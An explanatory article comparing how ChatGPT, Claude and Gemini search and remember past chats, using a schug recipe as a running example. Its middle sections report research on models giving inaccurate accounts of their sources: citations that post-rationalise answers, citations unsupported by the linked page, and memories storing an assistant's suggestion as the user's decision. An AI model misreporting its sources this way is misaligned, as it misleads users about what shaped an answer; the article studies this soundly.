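Each method covers some of the other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to run both. But the results are hard to combine because, as Steininger explains in *Hybrid Search Fusion*, the two kinds of score are on incompatible scales. A BM25 score can be 3 or 30, depending on the query, while a cosine similarity never exceeds 1. If the software simply added them, the keyword score would usually outweigh the other.

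Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by ignoring the scores and using only the order. A passage in first place on a list gets 1 ÷ 61, one in second place gets 1 ÷ 62, and so on:

points from each list = 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

The software adds a passage's points from both lists. The number 60 is conventional. Rank fusion is the default in Cloudflare's search product, and the product's documentation, *Hybrid search*, recommends it for most uses.

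This example uses invented ranks and does not represent OpenAI's design. The user asks how many chillies they settled on for the schug, and the software finds three recipe chats. One is about a falafel dinner and mentions schug several times as a side dish, so it ranks first by keywords. The March chat ranks second by keywords but first by meaning. In the third chat, the user cut down the chillies in a harissa.

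| Chat | Rank by keywords | Rank by meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falafel dinner | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 |
| Schug recipe from March | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| Harissa with fewer chillies | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |

The March chat narrowly ranks first, although keywords alone would have put the falafel chat first. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* explains that developers can give either list more weight. If the keyword list counted double, the falafel chat would win by 0.04866 to 0.04865. The right weights depend on the question, since a search for an error code needs more weight on keywords and a search for a half-remembered idea needs more on meaning.

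Rank fusion also favours passages that do moderately well on both lists. A passage ranked fiftieth on both gets 0.0182 points, more than the 0.0164 for a passage ranked first on one list and missing from the other. This is usually sensible, but it can rank the one chat that contains the exact code the user wants too low.

File search then ranks the results again to pick the most relevant. Developers can also set a minimum score. A high minimum keeps out weak matches but, according to OpenAI's guide, may exclude useful ones too. A fairly high minimum has some appeal for memory because, if the March chat no longer existed, returning nothing would be better than returning the harissa.

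None of the formulas above uses dates. If someone wrote a training plan in January and revised it in March and May, all three versions would have much the same words and meaning, so they would get nearly equal scores, and the January plan could easily come first. Returning an old version of a plan is the typical failure at this step. To avoid it, the software has to favour recent chats, or at least give the model all three versions with their dates. But favouring recent chats makes old ones harder to find, and people often search for something old.

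OpenAI has not disclosed how ChatGPT ranks old chats. It came closest in the May announcement, where it wrote that the list of sources may show "some of the most relevant past chats" instead of all those ChatGPT searched and referenced. So one reply can draw on several conversations, and ChatGPT has some way to order them by relevance.

### Reading the results and answering

The search results have to fit in the context window. In February 2026, OpenAI set the input limit at 128,000 tokens for users who manually chose the Thinking version of its model. With nothing else in the window, that would hold 160 passages of 800 tokens, while the free plan's 27,000-token window would hold 33. Even the larger window could hold only a fraction of the 1,200 passages from a year of steady use, so a low-ranked passage may never reach the model.

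If the tool returns summaries, as Khemani found, the window can cover more chats, but the detail can be lost at another step. "The user made schug and later reduced the chillies" is an accurate summary that leaves out the number. Summaries written during a search still have a big advantage over the profile because they can be based on the question, whereas dreaming has to be done months before anyone knows what will matter. If the query mentions the number of chillies, there is good reason for the summary to include that there were five.

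The model can also misread a passage that contains the answer. In the March chat, eight appears in a neatly formatted list of ingredients, and five appears in a passing complaint further down. A careless reading gives eight instead of five. Old chats contain many conflicting details like these because they record people changing their minds. ChatGPT may have suggested three hotels, and the user may have rejected two and booked the third elsewhere.

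OpenAI has promised to list the chats ChatGPT uses but has said almost nothing else about this step. It has not described the model's instructions for handling conflicting results or for reporting that a search found nothing.

### How the failures multiply

For ChatGPT to give the right answer, every step has to work. Suppose it searches 95% of the time when it should, the search then finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model reads that passage correctly 95% of the time. These figures are invented, but not pessimistic. The overall success rate would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%.

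ChatGPT would get about 19 out of 100 questions wrong. It would fail to search in 5 cases, find the wrong passage or none in 9 or 10, and misread the right passage in about 4. If every search found the right passage, ChatGPT would still answer only 90% of questions correctly, because it would fail to search or misread the passage just as often.

The search is less likely to succeed when a question needs two details. If the user wants to compare the March schug with the summer harissa, for example, ChatGPT must find both. With the same figures, the success rate falls to about 73% if the two searches are independent.

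If the first results are plainly irrelevant, the model can search again with different words. If that fixed half of the failed searches, the middle figure would rise from 90% to 95% and the total to about 86%. But the model has to recognize that the first search failed, which is easy when it returns nothing and harder when it returns the wrong harissa recipe with a clear number of chillies.

This arithmetic also shows why OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT finds details "more reliably" is hard to interpret. An improvement to any of the steps would look the same to a user. Tests of the whole process can measure how often the answer is right, but they can't easily show which step failed.

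### Faster searches, and more people with access

OpenAI announced faster searches in May 2026 but did not say how long a search took before or after the change. A search that takes several seconds is worth running only when the question clearly calls for one. If searches are quicker, ChatGPT could also run one when it is unsure whether it needs to, or search twice, and either would reduce the failures described above. OpenAI has not said that it used the extra speed in this way, but its tea example suggests that it wanted ChatGPT to draw on chat history more readily.

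The same update improved the model's use of uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts. This gives ChatGPT more places to find an answer. For example, the final schug recipe might be in an email to a friend. But searching more sources also turns up more near-matches to rank.

OpenAI first offered these changes to Plus and Pro users on the web. On 9 June it began extending the "personalization improvements" to Go and Free, and said that responses on the free plan would draw on "a reduced set of past chats". It didn't say how it chooses the set, or whether Go and Free users also got the faster search. A limit like this affects the recall of old details more than weak ranking would, because the search cannot find a chat outside the set.

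### The search box that users operate

Users can filter results by type in the sidebar search box, which OpenAI improved in July 2026. In August OpenAI added folders and began matching conversation titles on the web, iOS and Android.

The box and the personal context tool search some of the same material, but with the box, the user decides to search, chooses the words, looks through the results and opens a chat to read it. This removes several of the failures above. A person who types "schug" can easily tell which result is the falafel dinner, and when they open the March chat, they will see both the eight and the complaint that five would have been plenty.

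The search box is less helpful to someone who can't remember a useful word to search for. According to Tech Edition, ChatGPT's earlier manual search often failed to find the right result for people with many similar chats. OpenAI has not published how the new search ranks its results. It also leaves out locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 to hide selected conversations behind a PIN.

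If ChatGPT can't find a single exact detail, the search box is a good second try. Asking ChatGPT is better when the answer is spread over several chats, or when the user remembers only something vague, such as a green sauce mentioned in the spring.

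## How past chats appear as sources

Tapping the Sources icon under a reply opens a panel with links to the past chats ChatGPT used, so the user can check the answer. If ChatGPT gives the wrong number of chillies for the schug, the user can open the linked chat to see whether the search found the wrong recipe or the model misread the right one. The panel doesn't help if ChatGPT never searched, because it will have no past chats to link to.

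OpenAI says that, depending on the source, users may be able to open a chat, file or email, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a linked chat, or mark the source as relevant or not relevant. OpenAI does not explain how broadly a "not relevant" mark applies. It could keep the March chat out of similar answers or out of all later ones. Deleting the chat does not necessarily remove a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it.

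Since June 2026, conversations on the web with more than five responses can include a table of contents, which makes it easier to find the right part when checking a long chat.

### From past chats to memory sources

The January 2026 links covered only past chats. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI introduced a broader version called memory sources on all its consumer plans, starting on the web. The panel now lists saved memories and custom instructions as well as past chats. Plus and Pro users may also see files from their ChatGPT library and emails from a connected Gmail account.

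The panel also became useful for replies to questions that don't mention the past. Suppose a user asks for dinner ideas and every suggestion is meatless. The panel might list the saved memory "Is a vegetarian", which the user can delete if it's out of date. Without the panel, the user would have to notice the pattern, guess the cause and look through the memory settings.

Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes the memory summary, which followed in June, as a complement to this panel. The panel covers only what ChatGPT used for one reply.

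### An incomplete list

In its January release note, OpenAI (2026) wrote, "Any past chat used to answer your question now appears as a source." In May, however, OpenAI warned that memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer" and could omit some of the chats ChatGPT searched and referenced. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) likewise described the memory sources panel as showing "some of the context" behind a reply.

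The two statements can be reconciled if "used" means something narrower than "searched". A search might return twenty chats when only one contains the answer, and listing all twenty would be unhelpful. But OpenAI's warning also covers chats that ChatGPT "referenced", and it is hard to see how ChatGPT could reference a chat without using it. The later statement is the safer guide, so a chat's absence from the panel doesn't prove that ChatGPT ignored it.

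OpenAI said in May that it would make the view more comprehensive over time. Its October help page still includes the warning but doesn't specify how much the panel leaves out.

VentureBeat argued that memory sources, which it called "model-reported context", could conflict with the logs some companies keep of what an AI system retrieves, leaving administrators with two accounts of the same answer. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security company HiddenLayer, told VentureBeat that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own" for enterprises.

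The point about incompleteness is sound, since OpenAI concedes it. The conflict between logs mattered less at launch, because OpenAI released memory sources on its consumer plans, whose users have no retrieval log to compare them with. OpenAI hasn't said that the model writes the list. Its software could instead record which chats the search tool returned and display the top few. A software record would be reliable about what the model received, while the model's own account could be wrong even about that.

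Research on web search shows that omissions are hard for outsiders to detect. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that AI search systems logged with the pages they cited in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of ten pages per answer and left a median of five uncited. OpenAI's GPT-4o search models logged a median of two and cited a median of two, which looks like full disclosure.

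Strauss and colleagues doubted that GPT-4o's logs were complete. About 7% of the links in its answers did not appear in the logs, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI was trimming them to roughly the pages the answer cited. ChatGPT's users can check less than these researchers could, because they have only the panel and no log to compare it with.

### What a link can establish

If a link opens a conversation in the user's own history, that confirms the chat exists. It is harder to tell whether the chat supports the reply or whether it influenced the reply.

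*REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people remember their daily lives, notes that people can check a public fact against an outside source, but not a claim about what someone said in their own kitchen. They can't rely on their own memory either, since they are asking because they have forgotten. The voice assistant therefore stores a pointer from every record to its origin. ChatGPT's link to the March chat likewise lets the user check the answer against the original conversation.

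To see whether the chat supports the reply, the user has to read it and compare. Researchers have two standard measures for this. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them for web answers with citations attached to each sentence. ChatGPT's panel sits under the whole reply, so the versions here treat its sources as one group:

citation recall = statements that the sources fully support ÷ all statements that need support

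citation precision = sources that support a statement ÷ all sources listed

"Recall" here measures how much of the reply the user can verify, not memory. Precision measures how many of the links are worth opening.

Suppose ChatGPT makes five statements about the schug: the user made it in March, the recipe had eight chillies, the user found it too hot, they thought five chillies would have been plenty, and they later halved the garlic. The panel lists the March chat and the chats about the falafel dinner and the harissa recipe. The March chat supports the first four statements. The other two chats support none of the five, so nothing supports the claim about garlic.

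Citation recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and citation precision is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. If the panel listed only the March chat, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 80%. If it listed every chat in the account, recall would stay the same or rise, but precision would fall almost to zero. OpenAI shows some of the most relevant chats, which probably helps precision but risks omitting the one chat that supports a particular statement.

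Some statements need two sources. If ChatGPT reports that the schug had more chillies than the harissa, neither recipe alone supports the claim. Liu and colleagues count both sources as correct here because together they support the whole statement.

In a 2023 test of four AI search engines, human judges found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those products are now old, but the problem has lasted. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten newer models with web search. They collected the cited pages and had another model grade, on a five-level scale, how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page.

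Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed. The failure rate was 42.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Most citations were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it. The grading model agreed well with human judges on a sample, but the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses.

These figures don't measure the error rate of ChatGPT's links to old chats, and OpenAI has published no citation precision or recall for past chats. The rate could differ because web pages are messier than chats and OpenAI already holds the full text of the conversation. But the web results show that a capable model can link to a real page that doesn't support its answer, so it's still worth reading the linked chat before relying on a detail that matters.

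### Whether the chat shaped the answer

A source can support a statement that the model got from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

Their example is a question about the capital of Germany, which a model can answer with "Berlin" from its training alone. If it does that and then cites a retrieved page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader can't detect it, because the answer and the link would look the same if the model had relied on the page.

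Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built for answering from documents, cites the passages it uses. The model first answered a question from five passages, with citations. The researchers then added a few words from the answer to a different passage and asked again. If the model cites what it used, this change should not make it switch its citation to the altered passage.

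Command R+ often switched. It cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant to the question but had not been cited the first time, and in 12% of cases when the researchers added the words to a random passage.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

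This happened for about 14% of cited statements on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also found that the model almost never cited the same passages when they lacked the added words, so the words were causing the switch. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so 57% and 14% are hard to compare.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models that other developers had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense because the rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited.

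Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of both experiments. The altered passage does contain the words the researchers added, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that one. This reading seems generous in the Ledger case, since the four added words don't mention the film.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to begin a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, mattered less than they had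 expected.

If ChatGPT's models cite in a similar way, a question about schug could produce a link to the falafel dinner chat just because that chat contains the word. This is a guess about a different and much larger model, and OpenAI's software may choose the links without using the model.

A fourth experiment tested whether the legal authority a model named affected its verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same and replaced the legal authority with an unrelated one. Seven open models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. But replacing it changed their verdicts only 30% to 77% of the time on questions about human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and at most 22% of the time on a test about precedents. The samples were small, with about thirty cases per model in each comparison, and two authorities can sometimes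 lead to the same verdict. Even so, naming the right source was a poor guide to whether the model depended on it.

In all these tests, the models could often have known about Berlin or Heath Ledger from training, but ChatGPT could not have learned from training that this user settled on five chillies. If it gives that number along with the user's complaint about the heat, it almost certainly got the number from stored text about the user. That text might be a saved memory or the preloaded profile rather than the linked chat, but for most users the difference won't matter if the chat confirms the number.

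Faithfulness is a bigger concern when ChatGPT could have given the same answer to anyone. If it recommends adding coriander to schug and links the March chat, the advice may have come from training, and the chat may have added only the impression that ChatGPT remembered the user's taste.

Users can run a rough version of the swap test by asking the same question in a Temporary Chat with the Unpersonalized option, which leaves out memories and custom instructions. If ChatGPT gives the same advice there, the old chat may not have contributed much. A different answer is weaker evidence that the old chat mattered, because ChatGPT's replies vary even when nothing about the user has changed.

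### When the old chat is wrong

A link can pass all three checks and still support a false statement. Suppose ChatGPT told the user in March that fresh schug keeps for three months in the fridge, which is far too long. When the user asks again in November, ChatGPT finds the old reply, repeats "three months" and links the March chat. That chat exists, supports the answer and shaped it, but it is only evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in March, not of how long schug keeps.

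*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied errors like this in an assistant that remembers text and images. In one example, a stored record labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for photos of frangipani, the assistant finds the record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo. The researchers also planted errors in memories the assistant had been using to answer questions correctly, and 267 answers became wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them, or 78%.

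How a user can catch a mistake depends on where it began. The wrong label is in the assistant's record of the photo, so the user could catch it by opening the original. Rereading the March chat would not reveal the mistake about the fridge, because the chat itself is wrong. To check facts about the outside world, the user needs an outside source.

The original chat is more useful for settling who said something. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI memory systems keep track of who said what when they condense conversations into stored facts. They wrote 350 pairs of histories, each pair containing the same claim. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not confirm it on the user's behalf, such as an unconfirmed suggestion by the assistant.

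The researchers ran the histories through seven sets of memory-writing instructions on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims from the second version became memories with more authority than their source justified, such as a suggestion stored as the user's decision. The average rate of this error was 17.8%, compared with 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The one combination without the error stored none of those claims. The instructions were adapted from other memory products, so the results don't measure ChatGPT's own memory.

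For the schug, the equivalent would be ChatGPT suggesting lemon juice in March, then telling the user in November that they always add it. The linked chat would show that ChatGPT suggested the lemon and the user never replied to the suggestion. So when a reply describes something as the user's choice, it is worth checking whose message it came from.

### When the user shares a chat

If a user shares a conversation through a link, OpenAI leaves the memory sources out of the shared version. This is sensible, since the title of an old chat or an email can reveal something private, but it also means the recipient cannot check a claim about the past against the original conversation.

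Hiding the panel does not remove personal details from the reply. In the tea example from May, ChatGPT's answer opens by naming a tea house that the user visits often, so anyone who received that conversation could read the name without seeing the sources. Before sharing a personalised reply, users can check it for details from elsewhere in their history.

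## How Claude and Gemini recall past chats

Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini could both search a user's past conversations before OpenAI improved ChatGPT's search in January 2026. Gemini gained this ability in February 2025 and Claude in August 2025. Claude had search first and gained a memory of the user later, whereas ChatGPT had its preloaded profile before it had search.

### Claude's two search tools

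From 11 August 2025, subscribers to Claude's Max, Team and Enterprise plans could have Claude search their past chats, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A new chat began with no information about the user. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that Claude looked at old chats only when the user specifically asked.

Willison (2025), in a post titled *Claude Memory*, asked Claude to list its tools with their original names and descriptions. Two of the tools retrieve past chats. conversation_search searches them for relevant information, and recent_chats fetches them in chronological order, with optional "before" and "after" dates.

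Like the ChatGPT printouts, this list came from a model, but it has more support. Khemani had documented the same two tools, and *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) listed both again in April 2026. Anthropic's help page also describes the searches as tool calls.

Suppose the user had made the schug with Claude and now asks how many chillies they settled on. Claude sends a short query, such as "schug chillies", to conversation_search. The software returns excerpts from matching chats, which Claude reads before answering. *Reverse Engineering Anthropic's Conversational Architecture*, a blog post based on one outsider's observations, shows a request for up to five results, each with a link to its chat, and estimates the excerpts at 500 to 2,000 tokens or more.

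In 2025 the excerpts came from the raw conversations, so a long enough excerpt would have contained both the recipe and the user's later correction. ChatGPT's tool reportedly returns summaries, which could leave out either.

Claude handles requests based on time differently. *How Claude’s memory works*, another blog post, gives the example of asking what the user and Claude discussed in their last four conversations. That question contains no topic to search for, so Claude calls recent_chats, sorts the chats newest first and takes four. For a question about the start of November 2025, it can set "after" to 1 November and "before" to about a week later.

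Finding a half-remembered chat, such as one about "that hot sauce from the spring", requires searching by both topic and date. The description of conversation_search doesn't mention dates, and the one for recent_chats doesn't mention topics, so Claude would have to search by topic and check the dates of the results, or list the spring chats and look through them for the sauce.

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about its search method. Its help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, current in November 2026, says that the searches use retrieval-augmented generation, but doesn't specify whether the software matches words, meanings or both. The page also says that Claude can search all chats outside projects from an ordinary chat, but only the current project from inside one.

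### What a visible search tells the user

Claude shows each search as a tool call in the conversation, and its answer includes citations that link to the original chats. Willison welcomed this because users can see when and how Claude reads their history.

In August 2025, old chats could enter Claude's context window only through a tool call, so if the display showed no call, Claude had not read any history. ChatGPT's profile was already in the context window when a chat began, so there was no separate step to display.

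Willison (2026), in *llm-memory*, a collection of blog posts, describes an experiment spoiled by ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of the local neighbourhood and asked it to guess the location, then realised that it could tell from those chats that Willison was in Half Moon Bay, and had to run the whole experiment again. With Claude's original design, Willison would have seen whether the model had searched past chats.

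Visible search calls also help users correct a wrong answer. If Claude gives a typical number of chillies and no call appears, the user can ask it to check the old chat. If Claude did search but cited the harissa recipe, the user can add a detail that separates the two sauces. ChatGPT's Sources panel can also show that it used the wrong recipe, but an empty panel is weaker evidence that no search took place than a missing call in Claude.

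### Claude's standing memory

Khemani's essay *Claude Memory* (2025) attributed the difference between ChatGPT and Claude to their users. ChatGPT had a mass audience that wanted memory to work without thought or waiting. Khemani argued that Claude's more technical users would accept a delay in return for control and did not want extensive profiling.

Anthropic undercut that explanation on 11 September 2025, the day Khemani published the essay, by announcing a memory summary for Team plans. Enterprise plans followed a week later. Max subscribers got the feature on 23 October, with Pro subscribers due to follow over the next two weeks, and free users got it on 2 March 2026. Anthropic evidently thought many of Claude's users would like it to know something about them from the start of a chat.

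The first version was a profile that Claude rewrote every 24 hours and loaded into each new chat outside projects. Khemani estimated its length at roughly 1,000 tokens of complete sentences, a quarter the length of ChatGPT's dense profile. Users could read Claude's profile in their settings and ask for changes.

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries, sorted by category, that Claude reads and updates during conversations. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date should be available in the next chat instead of up to a day later. Since 25 August users have been able to view, edit and delete every entry under Topics in the settings. A few Team and Enterprise organisations still have the daily summary.

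OpenAI had made the opposite change a month earlier, moving from separate facts to dreaming, a background process that revises memories. Separate entries are easier for users to inspect and correct, but Claude's may become outdated because Anthropic describes no similar process.

It is also unclear how much of the new memory is preloaded. "Reads" could mean that the software puts every entry into the context window at the start, or that Claude opens only the entries that seem relevant. The second would be closer to search, though it would cover a small set of notes instead of the full chat history.

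Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants. Willison found that it is a prompt the user pastes into the old assistant, which then lists everything it has stored about them, using their own words where possible. Someone moving from ChatGPT might import the fact that they make schug, but Claude couldn't look up the number of chillies because it wouldn't have the March conversation.

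### Gemini's route to automatic recall

Google launched recall of past chats on 13 February 2025, two months before ChatGPT began to use chat history. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced that Gemini could answer questions about earlier discussions or summarise a previous conversation. The feature went first to English-language users of Gemini Advanced, the paid version. Citron wrote that Gemini "may indicate" in its sources when it had used past chats, a weaker commitment than OpenAI made in January 2026.

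In August 2025 Google went from having Gemini answer questions about old chats to having it use them without being asked. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn details and preferences from past conversations. In one of Google's examples, a user who has previously discussed a comic book asks for a birthday party theme "that's unique to me", and Gemini suggests one based on their favourite character, even though the user hasn't mentioned the comic book in the new chat.

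Google has published less about how Gemini stores memories. Khemani reports that Gemini's memories record when they were created and last updated.

In January 2026 Google began testing Personal Intelligence, which combines past chats with information from services such as Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube. Google's white paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains how the feature handles a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the hotel booking, then looks for past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes. It can also draw on old Gemini chats and Google searches before making a recommendation.

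The white paper attributes this to tool calls and "dense retrieval", which is search by embeddings. It says the model, Gemini 3, can read a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. That is two years of chats at 1,000 words a day, so Gemini 3 could in principle read many users' entire chat histories. But emails and photos often exceed this limit "by orders of magnitude", according to Venkatachary, so Google's software has to select and condense the relevant parts, a process Google calls "context packing".

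9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending past-chat recall to free users worldwide except in Europe, where it would arrive later. Google's notice for Canada, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, confirms that the setting was rolling out to all users there and was on by default.

Personal Intelligence had a narrower release. In March 2026 it was available only in English, to adults in the United States with a personal account and a paid Google AI plan. Its connections to other Google apps are off until the user turns them on. After setup, however, Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat unless the user switches it off for that chat.

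Gemini Live, the spoken version, originally couldn't use these memories. Android Authority reported that Google changed this some time after 23 May 2026, and that people who already used Personal Intelligence would get it in Live automatically.

Gemini gives users less consistent evidence of what it has read. It may display "Personalizing", and Google says it will "try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources. Users can also ask, "Did you use any info from past chats?" The answer is the model's own account, so it could be wrong in the same ways as citations. Google's "Try without personalization" option is a more useful check because it regenerates the reply without the personal material, so users can compare the two.

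### The three assistants compared

The table gives the latest details available for each assistant. Claude's are from November 2026, and most of Gemini's are from the first half of that year.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept ready for new chats | A profile written by dreaming, or the older saved memories | Entries grouped by topic; a daily summary in a few organisations | Details and preferences learned from chats, plus the user's instructions |
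| Searched on demand | Past chats; also files and Gmail for some users | Past chats, by topic or by time | Past chats and any connected Google apps |
| Shown to the user | A panel of sources that may be incomplete | The search itself, then links to the chats | Sometimes a "Personalizing" message or sources; the user can ask for more |
| Plans | Improved search on Plus and Pro; more limited recall on Free | Search on paid plans; memory on free and paid plans | Past chats on free and paid plans, with Europe later; Personal Intelligence on paid plans in the US (March 2026) |
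| Default | Chat history on for accounts that already had memory on; off in Europe at its 2025 launch | Search on; memory on for individuals but off in most older organisations | Past chats on; connected apps off |

### What loading and searching cost

A profile adds its tokens to every chat, and a search only to the chats where it runs. If a profile has P tokens and a search returns S tokens, the two add the same amount of text when the share of chats that include a search is:

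break-even share = P ÷ S

For someone who starts 100 chats a month, a 4,000-token profile adds 400,000 tokens. A search that returns five excerpts of 2,000 tokens each adds 10,000 tokens, so it would have to run in 40 of the 100 chats to match the profile. To match a 1,000-token profile like Claude's first one, it would have to run in only 10.

This counts each text once per chat and leaves out the computing needed to update the profile. Khemani thinks OpenAI used more of its computing to include a long profile in chats, while Anthropic used more to keep a short one up to date through a daily summary.

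Searching also adds a wait that a preloaded profile avoids. Venkatachary describes a "delicate balance" between speed and quality, which Google handles by answering general questions quickly and spending longer on personal ones. Users of Gemini's slower models can press "Answer now" if they don't want to wait.

The bigger difference appears when the user doesn't mention past chats. If a vegetarian asked Claude for dinner ideas in August 2025, nothing in the question would have prompted a search, and Claude could easily have suggested chicken. A profile containing "vegetarian" prevents that, though finding one small detail still requires a search.

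The companies probably ended up with both methods because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Khemani says ChatGPT and Claude have converged on a running profile plus search tools, and Anthropic's November 2026 help page still lists memory and chat search as separate features. Gemini also learns preferences and retrieves specific details, though Google hasn't disclosed how much Gemini loads in advance.

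On Claude's free plan, memory is on by default but chat search isn't available, so Claude may remember that a free user makes schug but be unable to find the recipe in a past chat.

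## How reliably past details are found

There is no official figure for how often ChatGPT finds a detail like the five chillies, as OpenAI's January release note didn't include one. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's June 2026 evaluation of dreaming and from independent tests of ChatGPT's first memory feature and of other systems that search old chats.

### OpenAI's June 2026 scores

When it released the new version of dreaming, OpenAI published scores for three of its goals for memory: recalling facts about the user, following the user's preferences, and staying current over time. It compared the saved memories of 2024, the 2025 combination of saved memories and the first version of dreaming, and the 2026 version of dreaming.

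To test recall, OpenAI gives the model a request that depends on a fact about the user, such as the earlier question about an underwater photography setup. In a test of preferences, a vegetarian might ask for meal ideas, and the suggestions should be vegetarian. In a test of staying current, the right answer depends on the date. If a user was planning a birthday party for Saturday, ChatGPT's answers on Sunday should treat that day as past.

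The Decoder reported that ChatGPT scored 41.5% on recalling facts in 2024, 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, failures fell from about one in three to about one in six. The score for following preferences rose to 71.3% from 31.4%, which the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC dates to 2024. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026) gives a 2024 score of 9.4% for staying current. This is a weak source, because it also states that OpenAI published no 2025 score for that aim. But a very low figure is plausible, since the saved-memory list had no routine for detecting that a trip was over.

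All of these numbers come from charts in OpenAI's June post, so the news reports don't independently confirm them. In describing the tests, OpenAI doesn't say how many questions it used or how old the facts were. It also says the model is "rewarded", a term from AI training, for using the right context. If OpenAI trained the system on similar requests, the scores probably overstate how well it handles real ones.

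The scores also can't be credited to the January search, because OpenAI didn't list it among the systems it compared. Saved memories and dreaming both prepare text before the user asks anything. The search tool may have been available during the 2026 test and may have helped, but OpenAI published no score with the search turned off. It didn't say whether the same model wrote the replies for all three systems.

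The photography example also tests recall of a recurring detail, the kind a profile keeps well. A system could do very well on such questions and still fail to find a number mentioned once in March.

### ChatGPT's results in 2024

Outside researchers tested ChatGPT's memory in August 2024, when it consisted only of saved memories. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about simulated users, and each question comes with its own chat history. The users reveal most facts in passing. For example, a user who has just bought a car reveals it by asking for help with car insurance.

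The researchers hid the relevant chats among unrelated ones. The shorter version of the benchmark has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, or three months of chats for someone who exchanges 1,000 words a day with ChatGPT. The longer version has about 1.5 million tokens, or three years of chats at the same rate.

LongMemEval has seven types of question. The examples here apply them to the schug.

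| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A fact the user mentioned | How many chillies did I settle on? |
| A fact the assistant gave | How much garlic was in your recipe? |
| A preference | What sauce should I make tonight? (The user dislikes very hot food.) |
| Facts from several chats | How many hot sauces have I made? |
| A fact that changed | Where do I keep the schug? (The user moved it from the fridge to the freezer.) |
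| Time | How long after the schug did I make the harissa? |
| Something never discussed | Which vinegar did I put in the schug? |

ChatGPT's memory worked only through its own app and website, so people had to type the test chats in by hand. The researchers used 97 of the test questions, each with a history of only three to six chats, and asked each question in a new chat. ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. When the researchers instead put the whole history into GPT-4o's context window, it answered 91.8% correctly, so most of the errors came from the memory feature rather than from GPT-4o misreading the chats.

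ChatGPT usually saved the relevant fact straight away, but as the chats went on, it often shortened its notes and lost the detail. It did worst on questions that needed information from several chats, scoring 44.1% with GPT-4o and 64.7% with the mini model. Wu and colleagues don't explain why the smaller model did better. The overall gap between the two models was 13 answers, and some of that could be chance.

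The trial was easier than the full benchmark because it left out questions about things never discussed and some questions about dates. It also left out all questions about facts the assistant gave, since ChatGPT didn't remember its own replies at the time.

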